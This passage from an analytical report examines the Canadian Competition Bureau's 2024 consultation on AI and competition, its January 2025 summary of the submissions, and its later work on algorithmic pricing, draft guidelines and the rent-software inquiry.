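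Several submissions doubted that Canadian law was "fully equipped to handle the complexities of AI-driven collusion", a phrase Baker McKenzie quotes from the Bureau's report. Option consommateurs pointed to the need to prove an agreement, and contrasted Canada's Competition Act with the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair practices without requiring such proof.

A recent amendment, which ICLE places in section 90.1 of the Act, extends civil review to agreements between non-competitors. This partly closes the gap in the law for hub-and-spoke arrangements. A charger shop and its software supplier aren't competitors, so the Bureau may be able to challenge their contract without showing that the two shops agreed with each other. The amendment doesn't help if the shops use separate programs that learn to charge $40.

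Brunton (2025), in *Tackling Algorithmic Collusion Without Reinventing the Wheel*, argues that the rules on abuse of dominance are the most promising way to deal with coordination through algorithms. Enforcers would then not have to look for an agreement. But when the Bureau considered abuse of dominance in its rental investigation, it found insufficient evidence because too few landlords used the software. This suggests that two small shops coordinating through algorithms might also escape the rules.

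ITIF's *Comments to Competition Bureau of Canada Regarding Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2025) argues against changing the law. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, submitted it to a later consultation on algorithmic pricing, which the Competition Bureau (2026) held in the summer of 2025. ITIF accepts that algorithms may raise prices without any agreement, but argues that this doesn't justify outlawing tacit collusion, because charging more than cost should be legal.

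ITIF is right that if a shop sees a rival selling a charger for $40 and matches the price, it is hard to say what the law should have required instead. Courts can't reasonably be expected to set the right price. Parliament could avoid this problem by regulating pricing software rather than prices, for instance by banning programs that use competitors' private data, but that wouldn't affect programs that use only public prices.

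Option consommateurs suggested guidelines on transparency and human supervision. Supervision might help if the person in charge knows what to look for, although a manager who sees profits rising has little reason to interfere. Transparency needs more care because, as the discussion paper warned, rules requiring competitors to share sensitive information can help them coordinate. If two competing charger shops had to publish how their programs respond to a price cut, each would know what to expect from the other. Explaining their programs to the Bureau in confidence would be safer.

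### Technology-neutral rules and the definition of AI

Most respondents who discussed regulation agreed with the discussion paper that rules should be technology-neutral. Such rules are less likely to go out of date, and small firms don't have to learn a separate set for AI. According to the Bureau's summary, respondents favoured principles such as transparency, consent and non-discrimination, which closely match the three that the Canadian Marketing Association proposed. These principles have more to do with privacy and equal treatment than with competition, and would do little about high prices. For example, the two shops could follow all three by disclosing their software, getting every customer's consent and charging everyone the same $40.

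Respondents also meant different things by neutrality. NetChoice meant applying the current Act to AI. Option consommateurs wanted a law neutral enough to catch algorithmic collusion, which would probably require changing the Act. Option consommateurs and the Canadian Marketing Association both supported neutral rules, but they also supported labelling AI-generated content, which is a rule specific to one technology.

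Respondents repeatedly asked for a clear definition of AI, and one suggestion was to adapt one from legislation. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was the obvious source until it lapsed, but its definition was very broad. It covered systems that process data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, using machine learning "or another technique" to make decisions or recommendations. A rule-based pricing program might well qualify, although the Canadian Marketing Association said such programs are not AI. Unlike a price-fixing law that applies to any technology, a labelling rule needs a definition so that businesses know whether it covers tools such as their photo editors.

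### What respondents asked the Bureau to do

Several submissions urged the Bureau to use its expanded market study powers. Suggested topics included competition within and between the layers of the AI stack, the use of AI for anti-competitive conduct, and how Canadian regulation compares with regulation elsewhere. A study of pricing software could be particularly useful because the Bureau could use court-ordered records to check whether sellers' profit margins rose after they adopted the software.

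Option consommateurs wanted the Bureau's merger reviews to consider whether a deal would make algorithmic coordination easier, and whether the buyer was after the other firm's database or algorithm. These questions go beyond market share, which may be a poor measure of the competitive strength of a small company with unusually good data. The group also wanted computer specialists to take part in merger reviews, and merging companies to describe their data and algorithms where necessary.

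Finally, respondents asked the Bureau to work with authorities in Britain, France, the European Union and the United States to share what they learn and align their policies. NetChoice argued that conflicting national rules could make it harder for Canadian firms to expand. Aligning policies is probably harder than sharing evidence. American and Canadian authorities both investigated RealPage, but within the same month the American authorities proposed a settlement and the Canadian authorities closed their case.

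## The January 2025 report and what the Bureau did next

On 16 September 2024, ten weeks after the deadline, Matthew Boswell, then Commissioner of Competition, gave the first public account of the submissions. He was opening a one-day conference on AI that the Bureau held in Ottawa and online. The Competition Bureau's *Canada's Competition Summit 2024* (2024) lists a keynote by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and a round table of regulators.

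In *Canada's Competition Summit 2024*, Boswell (2024) sorted the submissions into four themes: small and medium-sized businesses, policy and legislation, the ways AI markets differ from other digital markets, and harmful uses of AI. On small businesses, he said some respondents expected AI to help them compete by automating work, while others feared they would struggle to get data, technology and talent. He then said competition is at risk when "a handful of tech giants hold so much control", though it is unclear whether this was his own view or a respondent's.

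One difference he mentioned was that AI has a higher marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more customer. A social network can show its pages to another user for almost nothing, but a chatbot uses compute for every answer. A company that offers its chatbot for free therefore spends more as people use it more. This makes it harder to take over a market with a free product, but it also favours companies that own data centres.

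Boswell described algorithmic pricing as training algorithms to charge "the highest possible accepted price". That description fits personalised pricing better than software that cuts prices to clear stock. The Bureau later used a broader, more neutral definition.

In October, Boswell attended a summit where competition authorities from the G7 countries discussed concerns about AI (Competition Bureau, 2024). In the French version of its announcement, the Bureau wrote that its contributions drew on the Ottawa conference and the 2024 consultation. This is the clearest case of the Bureau using the submissions, although it did not say which ones. The aims it listed included interoperability between AI systems, which is close to what Salesforce had asked for.

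In November, the Competition Bureau (2024) published a report on the Ottawa conference, which it said over 500 people attended. Two of the report's five takeaways were that regulatory frameworks need to adapt to AI and that the role of large technology companies is contentious. The Bureau was more cautious about the law when it summarised the submissions two months later.

### The What We Heard report

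Boswell had promised a summary of the submissions by the end of 2024, and the Bureau published it on 27 January 2025. The Bureau described the summary in a news release that day and in more detail in its November 2025 note to the OECD. Baker McKenzie quoted the summary in a client alert.

In the release, the Competition Bureau gave four takeaways:

- AI is advancing quickly, from inputs to finished products, and this can either promote or hinder competition.
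- Investment is massive, and investment by large incumbents is "an area to monitor" because they might use their market power to stifle competition and innovation.
- AI can facilitate some anti-competitive conduct, and it "remains to be seen" whether existing law can deal with it effectively.
- Respondents viewed the consultation and the Bureau's role positively, and offered ideas for future work.

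Respondents' favourable view of the Bureau is not very informative, because they have good reason to be polite to an agency that may one day investigate them.

The emphasis had also changed since September. Boswell had stressed small businesses and transparency in his speech, but the takeaways mentioned neither and gave more prominence to incumbents' investment and the adequacy of the law. The consultation had closed before he spoke, so the change presumably reflects what the Bureau chose to stress.

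#### The Bureau's views and the respondents' views

The Bureau attributed only the last takeaway to respondents. It wrote the other three as plain statements, which made it easy to mistake respondents' opinions for the Bureau's findings. Lexpert made this mistake in its headline, *Artificial intelligence could spark anti-competitive conduct, Competition Bureau report finds*. The Bureau had collected opinions and hadn't investigated anyone. Baker McKenzie wrote that the Bureau "recognizes" that new or revised enforcement approaches may be required, which goes further than saying this remains to be seen.

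Baker McKenzie identifies one view as the Bureau's own, a preference for developing transparency rules strategically, because rules that cover too much might reduce the benefits of competition. Some respondents had called for such rules to stop firms from extending their market power. The Bureau's preference is consistent with its earlier warning that disclosure can help rivals coordinate.

#### "Several" and "many"

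The Bureau rarely reported how many submissions made a particular point, though there were only 28 and it could easily have counted. In its OECD note, it wrote that "several" submissions raised concerns about algorithmic collusion and that "many" encouraged further research, including market studies. Baker McKenzie writes that "several" urged the Bureau to use its market study powers. "Several" could mean three submissions, about a tenth of the total, or nine, about a third.

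Respondents' names would have been more useful than numbers. A class action firm may gain work if Parliament widens the law on collusion, so its doubts about existing law deserve a different weight from an academic's.

#### How well the summary matches the submissions

The largest mismatch between the submissions and the Bureau's account of them concerns existing law. At least three of the 28 respondents (the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and CCIA) told the Bureau that the law was sufficient. The Bureau left this view out of both its takeaways and its OECD note, although the note did report warnings against inflexible new rules. The Bureau's "It remains to be seen" is a sensible judgment, given that the law covers cartels but not tacit collusion. However, it is an incomplete summary of the submissions.

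The takeaway on investment leans towards the critics. According to The Logic, the large technology firms argued that the billions being spent were advancing the field, not cementing their own advantages. The OECD note is fairer to them. In it, the Bureau wrote that partnerships can give start-ups crucial resources and expertise, a point missing from the release, and that incumbents can also use exclusionary practices to eliminate rivals.

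The Bureau also reported "a high degree of consensus" that regulation should be technology-neutral, but the consensus was weaker than that phrase suggests. According to Baker McKenzie, several submissions wanted new enforcement measures specific to AI in deceptive marketing. Some respondents, such as Option consommateurs, favoured neutral rules with exceptions.

#### Drafting with AI

The Bureau drafted the report partly with AI, and its staff reviewed and edited the final text. For the first report it drafted this way, on the Ottawa conference, the Bureau had explained that an AI program summarised the discussions and wrote a first draft of the takeaways, which staff then fact-checked. The Bureau did not say in its January release whether it had used AI to process the submissions or only to help with the wording.

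A summary that drops a minority view can still read well, so an editor who checks only the draft won't notice the omission. But AI may not have caused the mismatches here, since people also leave things out when they reduce 28 documents to four points.

#### What the Bureau promised

The Bureau promised to "continue to engage" with partners, the international community, market participants and Canadians as it learned more. Boswell added that the submissions would shape its "understanding and future work". According to Baker McKenzie, the Bureau also planned to test its understanding during investigations and merger reviews in 2025. The Bureau did not commit to a new rule, a case, a market study or a date.

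### The Bureau's work since the report

The Bureau's later work often dealt with subjects that respondents had raised, but the reasons given for it mostly lay elsewhere.

| Start | Step | Stated reason or link |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Inquiry into rent-setting software | Public concern about housing costs |
| June 2025 | Consultation on algorithmic pricing | Growing use of pricing software; the AI report mentioned as background |
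| October 2025 | Draft guidelines on anti-competitive conduct and agreements | Changes to the Competition Act from 2022 to 2025 |
| June 2026 | Study of the food supply chain | Grocery prices |
| July 2026 | Draft guidelines on cartels | Changes to the Competition Act from 2022 to 2025 |

#### Rent-setting software

The Bureau began its inquiry into RealPage and Yardi the same month it published its AI report, but the pressure for the inquiry came from concerns about housing. PYMNTS's *Canada to Investigate Potential Rent Hikes by Corporate Landlords Using AI Software* (2024) reports that Industry Minister François-Philippe Champagne had formally asked the Bureau to look into RealPage's YieldStar software. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright traces the inquiry to public concern about affordability and possible collusion among landlords.

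According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Bureau examined three kinds of conduct:

- pooling landlords' private data to recommend rents
- using rules in the algorithm that could artificially raise the recommendations
- encouraging landlords to accept the recommendations, or making them hard to reject

If a building manager can accept a recommended rent with one click but has to justify every refusal, the recommendation starts to work like a decision. The software's supplier might therefore coordinate rents even though each landlord remains formally free to set its own.

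The Bureau closed the case in November 2025 because too few landlords used the software, so its decision did not clear any of these practices. At the same time, the Bureau issued guidance for landlords, property managers and software suppliers. Norton Rose Fulbright considers the Bureau's explanation of the case useful to businesses in any market where such tools are used.

This was the first real test of the question the Bureau had left open in January. It didn't settle that question, because the same conduct might break the law in a city where most landlords used the software.

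#### The consultation on algorithmic pricing

From 10 June to 4 August 2025, the Bureau consulted the public on algorithmic pricing. In its OECD note, it presented this consultation alongside the 2024 one but did not say that one had led to the other. It expected the responses to inform its priorities on competition and AI.

The new discussion paper was narrower and more precise than the 2024 paper. The Bureau defined algorithmic pricing by its automation, its aim of maximising profit, and its use of data. It distinguished dynamic pricing, which follows market conditions such as demand, stock and rivals' prices, from personalised pricing, which uses data about the customer. It acknowledged that the two are hard to tell apart in practice because firms often combine both kinds of data.

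The Bureau also explained how software could make predatory pricing cheaper. Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out a rival and recovering the loss later. Suppose an established shop buys phone chargers for $10 and sells them to a hundred customers a day for $30. A newcomer opens nearby. If the established shop cuts its price to $8 for everyone, it loses $200 a day. If its software can pick out the twenty customers likely to switch and offer the $8 price only to them, it loses $40 a day on those sales. It can recover that by charging the other eighty customers 50 cents more.

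The newcomer may then fail even though most customers were never offered a low price. But the Bureau pointed out that newcomers can use the same software to make better offers to a rival's customers, so the effect depends partly on who has better data. An established shop will usually know more about its own customers than a newcomer.

The Competition Bureau received more than 100 submissions, almost four times as many as in 2024, perhaps because many people have seen prices change when buying concert tickets or hailing rides. Its summary, published on 22 January 2026, reported four themes. Respondents thought that algorithmic pricing creates efficiencies, that it can lead to anti-competitive behaviour, that a lack of transparency about data could harm consumers, workers and competition, and that regulation should address anti-competitive conduct without stifling innovation.

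Opinions varied more than these themes suggest. According to CJME, some respondents wanted the government to ban algorithmic pricing outright, while others thought it would help small businesses respond faster to larger competitors. One respondent called the prices a "black box".

Respondents chose to write in, as they had in 2024, so the exercise was not a survey in the statistical sense. Lexpert's *Algorithmic pricing could spur anticompetitive behaviour* nevertheless called it a survey and reported what "the public believes".

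Jeanne Pratt, the acting commissioner, responded with almost the same promise of continued engagement that the Bureau had made a year earlier, and she announced no rule or case.

#### The draft guidelines

On 31 October 2025, the Competition Bureau (2025) published draft guidelines on anti-competitive conduct and agreements. They cover the civil provisions of the Act, including abuse of dominance. Guidelines show businesses how the Bureau intends to enforce the law, but don't change it. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025) gives 29 January 2026 as the deadline for comments.

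The law firm Blakes says digital ecosystems and large technology companies are "top of mind" for the Bureau in this draft. Without other factors, the Bureau would look for a market share of 50% before treating one firm as having the market power needed for abuse of dominance, or 65% for a jointly dominant group of firms. The threshold for the other provisions is 30%.

The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project attributed 85% of Canada's public cloud market to Amazon, Microsoft and Google together, well above the 65% threshold. But that threshold is for firms that act as a group, and the Bureau would also need to show that they had used their position anti-competitively.

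In July 2026 the Competition Bureau (2026) added draft guidelines on cartels, with comments due by 13 September. These come closest to addressing some respondents' doubts that the law could deal with collusion through AI. As Fasken's *Competition Bureau Proposes New Cartel Enforcement Guidelines* (2026) explains, the Bureau looks for a "meeting of the minds", which can be unspoken. Rivals who only follow each other's prices have not made an agreement. But if they also use practices that make coordination easier, the Bureau may infer one. Its examples include shared algorithms and tools that let competitors monitor each other's prices.

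If two shops both sell a charger for $40 and rely on the same pricing program, their shared use of it now counts as some evidence of an agreement, but not proof. Even shops with separate programs could come under suspicion if the Bureau reads its own example broadly, because almost any program that responds to a rival's price also monitors it. A court would then have to decide whether it was fair to infer an agreement.

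The Bureau is using both drafts to guide its enforcement until it issues final versions, which it does not appear to have done by early December 2026.

#### Other investigations and studies

The Competition Bureau had another pricing case under way before it published the AI report. On 24 July 2024, it announced a court order for records from Kalibrate, a company that gives petrol stations pricing guidance and information about their competitors. The Bureau wanted to know whether these products harm competition, and the case was still open in May 2026. Kalibrate's products resemble the arrangements that worried respondents, but the Bureau does not describe them as AI.

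Two of the big cloud owners also faced action, though not over AI. The Bureau took Google to the Competition Tribunal in November 2024 over online advertising technology. It is investigating an Amazon policy that lets the company penalise sellers on its Canadian marketplace for conduct such as charging much more than recent prices elsewhere. The Bureau's list of public investigations included no case against an AI developer or over an AI partnership.

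The position statements that the Competition Bureau had published by June 2026 don't include a merger review of an AI company either. The Bureau publishes statements on only some of its reviews, so it could have examined an AI deal without announcing the result.

The Bureau also does not appear to have begun the market study of AI that respondents requested. In June 2026 it chose to study food, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Competition Bureau to examine food supply chain competition* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Competition Bureau says Canadians concerned about complex grocery pricing practices* (2026) reports that in November the Bureau warned that complex grocery pricing could make it harder to compare prices. Option consommateurs had made a similar point about personalised prices in 2024, but confusing loyalty discounts can have the same effect without AI.

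Parliament has examined personalised pricing in more depth. In November 2026 the House of Commons ethics committee was studying the use of AI in algorithmic pricing. The Privacy Commissioner told the committee that federal privacy law already requires meaningful consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

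A week later, Air Canada, Ticketmaster, Amazon, Walmart and a retailers' group told MPs that they don't use surveillance pricing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Air Canada, Amazon, Walmart among companies denying use of surveillance pricing* (2026). If they used the term as the privacy commissioner did, to mean setting prices based on personal information, their denial does not cover software that tracks rivals' prices.
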